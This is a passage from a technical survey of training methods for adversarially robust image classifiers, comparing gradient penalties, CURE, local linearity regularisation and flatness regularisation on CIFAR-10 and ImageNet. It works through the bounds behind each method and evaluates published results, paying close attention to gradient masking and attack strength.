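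The penalty's remaining advantage is speed. It took less than half as long as seven-step adversarial training, which supports Finlay and Oberman's claim to be competitive in a fraction of the training time. Free adversarial training, which they added in the journal version, weakens that claim. With m = 2 it took 1.91 hours, slightly less than ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 0.4 points lower than the weaker finite-difference penalty's, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 6.5 points higher. The stronger penalty was still more robust than either network trained with the free method.

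The large difference between the exact and finite-difference penalties suggests that the finite step does more than save time. Finlay and Oberman also varied h with λ fixed at 1:

| Step size h | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 60.32% | 49.05% | 15.80% |
| 0.001 | 74.16% | 61.19% | 21.35% |
| 0.01 | 85.53% | 73.46% | 30.09% |
| 0.1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
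| 1 | 94.49% | 54.07% | 16.14% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose as the step size h grew to 0.1, where robust accuracy at 8/255 was more than twice that of the exact penalty. If the method worked only by approximating the gradient norm, smaller steps should have done at least as well as larger ones, so this result fits the idea that limiting the rise in loss over a finite distance is what helps. Rounding errors may also have contributed to the poor results at the smallest steps, since dividing by h = 0.0001 magnifies them ten thousand times. The effect of step size also matters for anyone repeating the work, because the preprint gives h = 0.01 for all its networks, but its best ℓ∞ network used 0.1.

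The two penalties differ in the same way in the ℓ2 experiments. At λ = 1, the exact ℓ2 penalty reduced the average gradient norm from 3.05 under ordinary training to 2.75, and the estimated ω at radius 0.5 from 1.80 to 1.31. The finite-difference version reduced them to 0.35 and 0.02, about the same as adversarial training at 8/255. The network trained with this version also had the largest average distance to an adversarial example, 0.81 against 0.74 for that adversarially trained network. Here, however, its clean accuracy was lower, 79.69% against 83.67%, and the adversarial training had used ℓ∞ attacks, so it was not designed for this test.

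### Results on ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the finite-difference ℓ2 penalty, using four consumer-grade GPUs. The accuracies below are top-5. An answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores, which is much easier than ranking it first.

| Training | Clean accuracy (top-5) | Robust accuracy, 2/255 (top-5) | Robust accuracy, 8/255 (top-5) | Hours |
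|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.06% | 9.79% | 1.06% | 20.30 |
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.34% | 29.44% | 2.47% | 32.60 |
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 89.74% | 47.21% | 4.07% | 33.87 |

Training on ImageNet with the penalty took roughly 33 hours on four GPUs. This was a real advance: earlier groups, Finlay and Oberman note, had used dozens or hundreds of GPUs for more than a week to train adversarially on ImageNet. They describe the extra time as 50%, but it is 61% to 67% by their own figures. The stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points and raised robust accuracy at 2/255 almost fivefold. At 8/255 it gave almost no protection, even by the lenient top-5 measure. This may be partly because the penalty was suited to ℓ2 attacks, while the table reports ℓ∞ attacks. Against ℓ2 attacks, it roughly tripled the average distance to an adversarial example, from 0.55 to 1.75. Finlay and Oberman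 did not train an ImageNet network adversarially because it would have taken too long, so their claim to match adversarial training is based only on CIFAR-10.

### Tests for gradient masking

Finlay and Oberman included three of the four attacks to detect gradient masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a loss that takes the class boundary into account. The Boundary attack uses no gradients. The LogBarrier attack is non-local, so it does not depend on the gradient close to the original image. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the four attacks found. PGD found it for most images, but another attack did better on what they call a significant portion. Using PGD alone would therefore have overstated the networks' robustness.

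They also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The size of the majority gives a guaranteed ℓ2 radius, and gradient masking cannot inflate it because the calculation involves no gradients. At a radius of 0.5, the network with the stronger ℓ2 penalty had a certified accuracy of 37%, compared with 8% for the undefended network. Networks trained specifically for smoothing reached 43% and 57%. This is good evidence that the ℓ2 penalty makes a network more stable, but the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network on its own. The evidence for the ℓ1-penalised network with 90.98% clean accuracy comes only from the four attacks.

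These tests were careful for 2019, but they did not include two stronger attacks, AutoAttack and the multi-targeted attack. Finlay and Oberman released scripts for downloading their trained networks, but there appears to be no published result of either attack on those networks. In 2020, Yang and colleagues trained new CIFAR-10 networks with the public code and got only 80.74% clean accuracy and 21.32% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, judged that no earlier gradient penalty, including this one, had been competitive on ImageNet, but they did not attack the 2019 networks either.

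## Local linearity as a training target, 2018 to 2019

In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, the finite-difference penalty worked better than the exact gradient penalty, probably because it also limited how much the loss curves between the image and a point some distance away. Two other methods penalise this curvature directly. CURE (2018) penalises changes in the input gradient, and the local linearity regularizer (LLR, 2019) penalises the error of a linear approximation to the loss.

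### Curvature and CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first looked at how adversarial training changes the loss. They took ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained them on adversarial examples for 10 to 20 more epochs, to separate the effect of those examples from the rest of training. They then compared the curvature of the loss around 100 test images before and after this extra training.

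They measured curvature with the Hessian H, which contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature along a different perpendicular direction. A few of these were large in the original networks, and the extra training reduced them sharply. This made the loss much closer to linear, so simple attacks worked almost as well as complex ones. At ε = 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%.

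An earlier hypothesis was that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their result somewhat surprising. The result and the hypothesis can be reconciled, because a linear loss makes a network vulnerable only if it is also steep.

To connect curvature with robustness, they assumed that the loss near the image is exactly quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the answer, g the input gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. At a Euclidean distance t from the image, the loss can have risen by at most ‖g‖t + ½νt². Setting this equal to c and solving for t gives a lower bound on the distance an attacker needs:

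t = (‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 if there is no curvature, 0.5 if ν = 4 and 0.33 if ν = 12. The gradient at the image is the same in all three cases, so a gradient penalty would be the same too.

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, while for two random directions it would be about 0.02. This alignment also makes a cheap penalty possible. Checking the curvature in every direction would take thousands of gradient computations, so CURE checks only one. It minimises the average of

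ℓ(x) + weight · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

where z is the FGSM direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a distance. If the loss is straight between the two points, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero.

The distance h has to be large enough to reveal curvature, because a ReLU network's scores are exactly linear in a tiny region around the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks for 20 epochs and raised h from 0 to 1.5 during the first five. They state that pixel values run from 0 to 255, but on that scale h = 1.5 moves each value by only 0.03 units. They may have used a scale from 0 to 1 instead, where h = 1.5 moves each value by about 7/255, close to the attack radius.

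The robust accuracies in the table are for 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Training | ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, clean | ResNet, robust | Wide ResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

CURE was less robust than adversarial training on both architectures, and on the wide network it was also 4.2 points less accurate on clean images, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are generous in describing the two methods as on par. The stronger result is that penalising curvature, without ever training on the loss at an attacked image, raised robust accuracy from zero to about 40%. It used two backward passes per update, compared with around ten for a strong attack.

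The robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the wide network's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack did no better. Qin and colleagues later ran the multi-targeted attack on a published CURE network and measured a robust accuracy of 37.57%.

### Attack steps and the local linearity measure

Adversarial training with too few PGD steps can leave the loss far from linear. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained wide CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps. Throughout training, they used 50 PGD steps to estimate the local linearity measure γ, the largest error of the linear approximation within that radius. It was of order 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps and of order 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Because the loss is a negative logarithm,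 an error of 10 means that the correct class's probability predicted from the linear approximation can be wrong by a factor of about 22,000, compared with about 1.1 for an error of 0.1. The networks trained with one or two steps were the ones described earlier whose robust accuracy fell to 0.0% under a strong attack.

This suggested to Qin and colleagues that they could reduce γ directly and do without most of the attack steps. Their justification is the bound given in the first section, and its proof is short. Add and subtract the linear term:

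ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) ]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is at most γ by definition. For every permitted δ, therefore,

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

LLR penalises both terms on the right. Write δ_LLR for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is furthest from the true loss. Training then minimises the average of

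ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ_LLRᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

where λ sets the strength of the linearity penalty and μ that of the slope penalty.

### An example with one pixel

In a simple example, an image has one pixel, which an attacker may change by an amount u of up to 0.03 in either direction. We can compare two losses, each measured as the change from its value at the original image.

| | Loss A: 2u | Loss B: 0.1u + 1000u² |
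|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 2 | 0.1 |
| Squared gradient penalty | 4 | 0.01 |
| Largest rise in loss | 0.06 | 0.903 |
| γ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Slope term plus γ | 0.06 | 0.903 |

Loss B rises fifteen times as much as loss A, but its gradient penalty is 400 times smaller, so training with a gradient penalty alone would favour B. The sum in the last row matches the true rise in both cases, so penalising that sum favours A.

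The same losses help explain why the step size h mattered so much in Finlay and Oberman's experiments. With h = 0.01, their finite-difference quotient is 2 for loss A and 10.1 for loss B, which ranks the two losses correctly. With h = 0.0001, it is 2 for A and 0.2 for B, and the ranking is wrong again.

Gradient penalties allow losses like B but do not always produce them. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a gradient penalty and adversarial training each reduced the linearity error by about two orders of magnitude compared with ordinary training, although adversarial training reduced it further. They averaged the error over random perturbations, so they could have missed a sharp bend in one direction.

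### The algorithm and its settings

Finding δ_LLR takes an inner search like the one in adversarial training. For each batch of images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the clean loss ℓ(x) and the input gradient ∇ℓ(x) for each image.
2. Start δ at a random point, with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
3. Move δ in the direction that increases the linearity violation | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |, and return any value that has strayed beyond ε to the nearest permitted one. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
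4. At the final δ, multiply the violation by λ and | δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | by μ, and add both to the clean loss.
5. Update the weights. The penalties contain ∇ℓ(x), which depends on the weights, so this update needs double backpropagation.

(The published pseudocode has a minus sign in step 3, which is correct only if the optimiser is set to maximise.)

The random start is essential. Apart from its sign, the derivative of the violation with respect to δ is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), which is zero at δ = 0, so a search that began at the image itself would never move. CURE penalises this same difference in gradients at one chosen point, while LLR uses it to search for a point where the linear approximation fails badly.

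Qin and colleagues chose λ and μ by trying many combinations. They published these settings:

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide-ResNet-28-8 or 40-8 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 |
| Weight on the clean loss | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| λ (linearity) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| μ (slope) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Inner search steps | 10 or 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Training epochs | 110 | 100 | 55 |
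| Epochs while ε increases | 15 | 20 | 90 |
| Batch size | 256 | 512 | 512 |

The search uses Adam, a standard optimiser, with a step size of 0.1. That is more than three times 8/255, so the first step can take most pixel values to the edge of the permitted range.

The radius ε starts at zero, where both penalties are also zero, and increases gradually to its full value. The network therefore begins with ordinary training, and the restriction tightens as it learns. The last column can't be right as printed, because a network trained for 55 epochs would stop before ε reached 16/255 if the increase takes 90 epochs.

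Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), because LLR requires a smooth loss. Softplus approaches ReLU when u is far from zero, but its slope changes gradually. A ReLU network's scores are linear around the image and then bend abruptly where a neuron switches on or off, and the gradient at the image contains no information about these bends.

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch. Qin and colleagues took these statistics from the clean images, even when computing the loss at x + δ. Otherwise the network would be a slightly different function at x and x + δ, and γ would include that difference as well as the bending of the loss.

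### When linearity is enough

One reviewer of the paper by Qin and colleagues noticed a weakness in the slope term. The bound requires δᵀ∇ℓ(x) to be small for every permitted perturbation, but the penalty includes only its value at δ_LLR, which is chosen for a different purpose. The natural choice would be to penalise the norm of the gradient. In the extreme case of a perfectly linear loss, the search for δ_LLR has a flat objective, so δ stays at its random starting point. On a CIFAR-10 image with derivatives of similar size, the slope term would then be only about a hundredth of its worst-case value, because most of the random contributions cancel.

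In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Qin and colleagues wrote that they had tried the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. With a small weight it did no better than γ alone, and with a large weight clean accuracy dropped to 80%. They suggested that the norm is a looser bound and restricts the loss in all directions. The alignment that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured may also help LLR, because if the loss curves most along the gradient, δ_LLR will usually lie along the gradient anyway.

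There is a more basic reason why a steep, straight loss is not a serious danger. Cross-entropy is never negative. If the loss rises steeply along a straight line in one direction, it falls just as steeply in the opposite direction, and it would soon drop below zero. Since ℓ(x − δ) ≥ 0 and the linear approximation is off by at most γ,

δᵀ∇ℓ(x) ≤ ℓ(x) + γ(ε, x)

An image with a low clean loss and a small γ therefore cannot lie on a steep slope.

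Qin and colleagues derived a different bound, in which the slope term vanishes as γ does, even if the clean loss stays fixed. It starts from a quadratic model of the loss:

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀGδ + error

G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the Hessian the loss would have if the network's scores were linear in the pixels. It captures only the curvature of the cross-entropy function, which is present even when the scores are linear. The error term contains the curvature of the scores and everything beyond second order. Rearranging the model shows that ½δᵀGδ is at most γ plus the size of the error.

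The slope and G are related through the probabilities. Suppose that, to first order, a perturbation changes the score of class i by Δᵢ. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives two facts:

- the slope term δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is the average of the Δᵢ, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the change for the correct class;
- δᵀGδ is the variance of the Δᵢ under the same probabilities.

A variance is an average of squared distances from the mean. The correct class alone contributes its probability p_y times the square of its distance, and that distance is the size of the slope term. The variance is therefore at least p_y · (δᵀ∇ℓ(x))², which gives

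| δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | ≤ √( 2(γ + |error|) / p_y )

Suppose the network assigns an image a correct-class probability of 0.9, and γ = 0.1. Ignoring the error, the slope can add at most √(0.2/0.9) = 0.47 to the loss, so the total rise is at most 0.57. The clean loss is 0.105, so the worst possible loss is 0.68, which corresponds to a correct-class probability of 0.51, just enough to guarantee the right answer.

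Because of the square root, reducing γ a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, reduces the slope bound only tenfold, from 0.47 to 0.047. The bound is also looser for images that the network classifies with little confidence, reaching 1.41 at p_y = 0.1 and γ = 0.1. The error term is the least certain part of the argument, because it must be small but the training objective does not measure it. In practice, networks trained with λγ alone became robust, though adding the slope term improved them, especially on ImageNet.

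### Why minimise an upper bound?

Another reviewer asked why minimising an upper bound on the rise in loss should be better than minimising the adversarial loss itself, as adversarial training does. In a reply published by NeurIPS, Qin and colleagues agreed that adversarial training would be effective if PGD reliably found the worst perturbation. Their case for the bound rests on the computation this requires. On ImageNet, PGD can take 30 steps per update, and using fewer can lead to gradient masking. The closer the loss is to linear, the easier the worst perturbation is to find, and if the loss is exactly linear, PGD needs only one step.

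Training LLR with few inner steps depends on a short search for γ being more reliable than a short attack. This is plausible because a network in adversarial training can lower its training loss either by making the loss low everywhere near the image or by bending the loss surface so that a short attack ends somewhere harmless. Adversarial training does not penalise this bending, but LLR does wherever its search finds the resulting increase in γ. The measurements fit this explanation. After training with two inner steps, LLR networks had values of γ on test images similar to those of networks trained adversarially with 20 steps, while two-step adversarial training left much larger values. One step was too few for either method.

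LLR's bound is exact, but training uses an estimate of γ that may be too low. *SOAR* (2020) shows the risk of relying on an approximate bound. Its penalty uses a second-order approximation to the maximum loss an attacker can cause. Networks trained with this penalty did better against the attacks first used to test them than against AutoAttack, where one targeted attack reduced robust accuracy to 18.25% at 8/255. *SOAR* lists some gradient masking and the looseness of the approximate bound among the possible causes.

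In their reply, Qin and colleagues also made a weaker claim about training speed for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet. They used 10 or 15 inner steps on CIFAR-10, more than the seven used by Mądry and colleagues, and explained that they had optimised for robustness instead of training time. On ImageNet, LLR with two steps was about as fast as CURE. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) calls the saving from curvature and linearity penalties "real but partial", since each still needs derivatives that ordinary training does not.

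### Flatness or linearity

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, questioned whether linearity is necessary at all. They proposed penalising the steepest slope anywhere within the radius:

F(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖∇ℓ(x′)‖₁

The straight path from x to any permitted point stays within the radius, and the loss is no steeper than F anywhere along it, so the loss can rise by at most εF. Local flatness regularisation uses PGD to search for the steepest point and adds λ times the gradient norm there to the loss. An ordinary gradient penalty is the special case with a search radius of zero.

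For the one-pixel losses above, F is 2 for A and 60.1 for B. This gives bounds on the rise of 0.06 for A and 1.803 for B, so this penalty also favours A, although B's bound is twice the true rise.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Its robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 96.99%, compared with 95.59% for LLR and 95.14% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 99.40%, slightly below LLR's 99.55%. They also plotted the loss around two test images, described the surfaces as flat rather than linear, and concluded that flatness is what matters. The evidence is thin because MNIST is an easy dataset, the LLR networks used λ and μ values that Qin and colleagues had chosen for CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues attacked the networks only with FGSM and PGD.

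A flat loss is close to linear, so the contrast between flat and linear is also misleading. If no slope within the radius exceeds F, then the true change in loss and the change predicted from the gradient are each at most εF, so γ is at most 2εF, and reducing F limits γ as well. Xu and colleagues are right, though, that a linear loss gives no protection if it is steep, which is why Qin and colleagues' bound includes a slope term.

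Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) provided a more direct test in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They divided the curvature of the loss by its gradient norm, so that smaller gradients alone would not lower the measure. They then built networks with low normalised curvature by limiting how much each layer can amplify its input and by using a smooth activation whose sharpness is learned during training. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, under ℓ2 PGD with radius 0.2.

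| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.42% | 16.11% | 19.66 | 270.89 |
| Low curvature | 77.16% | 17.66% | 22.04 | 69.50 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.20% | 38.09% | 8.86 | 89.47 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 77.29% | 42.70% | 9.87 | 25.30 |
| CURE | 76.48% | 39.04% | 8.86 | 116.31 |
| Adversarial | 76.96% | 44.98% | 7.99 | 63.79 |

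Cutting the normalised curvature to about a quarter raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points when the gradients stayed large. The gradient penalty raised it by 22 points, and combining the two added another 4.6 points. Although CURE was designed to reduce curvature, it ended with the same gradient norm as the gradient penalty and nearly the same robust accuracy. Much of its effect here may therefore have come from smaller gradients.

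The combined method kept 0.3 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training but was 2.3 points less robust, so the table does not show an advantage at equal robustness. The small radius also favours the gradient penalty, because the slope's contribution to the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the image, while curvature's contribution grows with the square of that distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-sized image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. This is almost nine times the radius in this test, and curvature matters far more at that distance.

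## What LLR achieved on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Qin and colleagues tested LLR on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and on ImageNet at 4/255 and 16/255. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was a few points higher than that of adversarial training, TRADES and CURE. On ImageNet at 4/255, its lead was larger, and training took about a fifth of the time. At 16/255, LLR lost a lot of clean accuracy and gained no robustness.

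### CIFAR-10

Published robustness figures are hard to compare, because papers differ in the network, the activation function and the training schedule as well as in the method. Qin and colleagues therefore retrained the three rival methods themselves, with the same Wide-ResNet-28-8 network, softplus activation and learning-rate schedule that they used for LLR. They then attacked all 10,000 test images in three ways:

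- PGD with 20 steps, each a tenth of the radius;
- an untargeted attack, which tries to push the highest wrong score above the correct one;
- the multi-targeted attack, which tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

The untargeted and multi-targeted attacks compare class scores directly instead of using cross-entropy. Both take 200 steps with the Adam optimiser from each of 20 random starting points. The multi-targeted attack repeats this for each of the nine incorrect classes in CIFAR-10, so it makes 180 attempts on each image, or 36,000 steps.

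| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Robust, untargeted | Robust, multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training looks the most robust under 20-step PGD and the untargeted attack, but it is less robust than both LLR and TRADES under the multi-targeted attack. Under that attack, LLR was 2.3 points more robust than adversarial training, and it was also 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. TRADES was 1.7 points less robust than LLR but 0.6 points more accurate on clean images.

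These gaps are small, and with 10,000 test images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. Qin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between networks trained the same way.

On a deeper network, Wide-ResNet-40-8, LLR reached 86.28% clean accuracy and 52.81% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. The softplus version of adversarial training reached 85.27% and 49.79%, and TRADES reached 88.11% and 50.53%. LLR was again less accurate than TRADES on clean images (by 1.8 points) but more robust (by 2.3 points).

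The results for the deeper network also show why it was important to retrain the other methods with softplus. Under the multi-targeted attack, adversarial training reached only 46.89% with ReLU, 2.9 points less than with softplus. That gap is almost as large as LLR's 3.0-point lead over adversarial training when both used softplus. If Qin and colleagues had compared LLR only with ReLU networks, its lead would have looked about twice as large.

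*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* claims only to match the best existing result on CIFAR-10. The Wide-ResNet-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues published with TRADES kept 52.58% accuracy under the same multi-targeted attack, 0.2 points less than LLR. Its clean accuracy was 84.91%, 1.4 points lower than LLR's, although the two networks also differ in architecture.

### From weak attacks to strong ones

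Qin and colleagues argued that LLR makes robustness easier to measure, because when the loss is nearly linear, a weak attack should find most of the adversarial examples that a strong one would. To check this, they ran increasingly strong attacks on the Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks. LLR's robust accuracy fell 2.2 points, from 53.32% to 51.14%, while that of adversarial training fell 5.6 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%. They suggested that adversarial training may have left some gradient masking.

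The other methods' results make this evidence less clear. TRADES lost only 1.0 point of accuracy between the untargeted and multi-targeted attacks, compared with 1.9 points each for LLR and CURE and 5.2 for adversarial training. TRADES has no explicit linearity penalty, so a network can hold up well against stronger attacks without one. The published adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 45.92% to 44.54%, which is also a smaller loss than LLR's. The large drop seems specific to the networks that Qin and colleagues adversarially trained themselves.

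### Training with one or two steps

A separate experiment tested whether LLR works with a very short inner search. Qin and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks with one or two search steps, using either adversarial training or LLR. They set the weight μ of the slope term to zero, so LLR penalised only the linearity measure γ. The last two rows below come from another experiment on the same architecture, presumably with the ten search steps they normally used for it.

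| Training | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR, γ only | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR, γ only | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |
| LLR, γ only | 10 | 84.75% | 49.38% |
| LLR, γ and slope | 10 | 86.83% | 51.13% |

With two steps, LLR produced a robust network, but adversarial training did not. A 50-step attack on the two-step adversarially trained network found perturbations that looked like random noise, which is often a sign of gradient masking. With a single step, LLR was almost as vulnerable as adversarial training.

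The collapse of two-step adversarial training depends partly on the step size and learning-rate schedule, and with different choices two steps can be enough at this radius. The experiment is good evidence that LLR works with a short search under conditions where adversarial training fails, but it does not prove that adversarial training always needs more steps.

Two-step LLR also has the highest clean accuracy of any substantially robust network in the experiments. Its robust accuracy almost equals that of Mądry and colleagues' published network (44.54%), and its clean accuracy is 3.2 points higher (90.46% against 87.25%). But the two networks were trained with different recipes, so the method may not be the only reason for the gap.

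Increasing the number of search steps from two to ten lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points. This is probably because a shorter search finds smaller violations of linearity, which weakens the penalty. The number of steps is therefore another way to trade clean accuracy against robustness, and it also affects training time.

### ImageNet at 4/255

The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-152, a much larger network. They compared LLR with adversarial training and a denoising model, which adds layers that smooth the network's internal features. For perturbations of 4/255, Qin and colleagues trained both comparison models themselves with 30 PGD steps per update, while LLR used two search steps. They also tried TRADES but could not get competitive results. For 16/255, they compared LLR with networks that other researchers had published.

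| Training | Radius | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, untargeted | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising | 4/255 | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| LLR | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Denoising | 16/255 | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| LLR | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

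The last column shows how often the attacker makes the network give a specific wrong class, chosen at random for each image, so lower figures are better. At 4/255 this is so difficult that the three methods' figures barely differ.

On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR was 3.5 points more accurate than adversarial training on clean images and 7.3 points more robust. Qin and colleagues evaluated the networks on only the first 1,000 test images, to save computation. If each network had been tested on a separate, independent sample of that size, the robustness gap would be more than three times its standard error, but the clean-accuracy gap would be less than twice its standard error. The networks were all tested on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the evidence for better robustness is still much stronger than the evidence for better clean accuracy.

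The attack was also weaker than on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues left out the multi-targeted attack because it could take several days on ImageNet even with 50 GPUs. The reported robust accuracies may therefore be too high. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on another group's adversarially trained ImageNet network, its robust accuracy fell from a reported 33.38% to 27.6%, but they did not test the LLR network. On CIFAR-10, switching to the multi-targeted attack improved LLR's results relative to adversarial training, so there is no particular reason to expect that a stronger attack would remove its lead on ImageNet.

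Training the LLR network took 7 hours on 128 TPUv3 cores, Google's machine-learning processors, while adversarial training took 36 hours on the same hardware. Both ran for 110 epochs. Adversarial training used 30 inner steps, fifteen times as many as LLR, but took only about five times as long because each LLR update also needs the clean image's input gradient and double backpropagation. Adversarial training with fewer steps would have been faster, reducing LLR's advantage, but Qin and colleagues give no ImageNet results for it.

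Adversarial training soon produced better results on ImageNet too. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced ReLU with smooth activation functions and reported a network that beat the best earlier result by 9.5 percentage points on clean images and 11.6 under attack. The network also had a different architecture, EfficientNet-L1, so the gain cannot be credited to the training method alone.

### The failure at 16/255

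At 16/255, LLR's clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower than adversarial training's and 15.6 points lower than the denoising model's. LLR was also slightly less robust than both, and an attacker could make it give a randomly chosen wrong answer on 43.8% of the images. It needed ten search steps instead of two, so it saved less computation.

Qin and colleagues suggested that a radius of 16/255 is too large, because the attacked images contained visible parts of objects from other classes. In a picture of a bobsled, the attack removed the curbs beside it and added faint shapes to the white background. A network that changes its answer in such a case is making a somewhat reasonable mistake.

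This may explain why all three networks kept less than 8% robust accuracy, but it does not explain why LLR lost so much more clean accuracy than the others. LLR may have lost more because it penalises any bending of the loss within the radius, including bending that would not help an attacker. This penalty becomes much more restrictive as the radius grows. If the loss is roughly quadratic, quadrupling the radius makes γ sixteen times as large. The settings also differed, with a larger weight on the slope term and about half as many training epochs. Qin and colleagues did not test which of these differences was responsible.

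### What the slope term adds

To see how far reducing γ is enough by itself, Qin and colleagues removed the slope term from LLR and trained the networks again.

On CIFAR-10, this lowered clean accuracy from 86.83% to 84.75% and robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack from 51.13% to 49.38%. The network was no longer clearly better than adversarial training, since it was 0.6 points more robust but 0.4 points less accurate on clean images.

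Removing the slope term had a larger effect on ImageNet. At 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 72.7% to 71.4%, and robust accuracy under the untargeted attack fell from 47.0% to 41.3%. The random-target attack's success rate rose from 0.4% to 1.9%. LLR's lead over adversarial training in robust accuracy shrank from 7.3 points to 1.6, which is too small to be good evidence of a difference on a sample of 1,000 images.

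Most of LLR's advantage over adversarial training on these accuracy measures therefore depended on the slope term. The linearity penalty was mainly responsible for the networks' robustness, and it was enough by itself for two-step training on CIFAR-10. Using both terms gave higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images, which is unusual because restricting a network more strongly often lowers clean accuracy. The γ-only networks might have done better with a different weight λ, but Qin and colleagues give only one value for each dataset and radius.

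### Tests by other researchers

AutoAttack found almost the same robust accuracy for the deeper CIFAR-10 network as the original evaluation, with much less computation. It takes at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random-search queries per image, while the original evaluation took up to 36,000 gradient steps.

The results of the individual attacks help in checking for gradient masking. Croce and Hein measured 55.70% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, 52.85% under the targeted gradient attack, 53.28% under FAB and 60.01% under Square Attack. Adding the other three attacks to the targeted one fooled the network on only one more image in 10,000. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the least successful. If misleading gradients had been protecting the network, Square Attack should have done relatively well.

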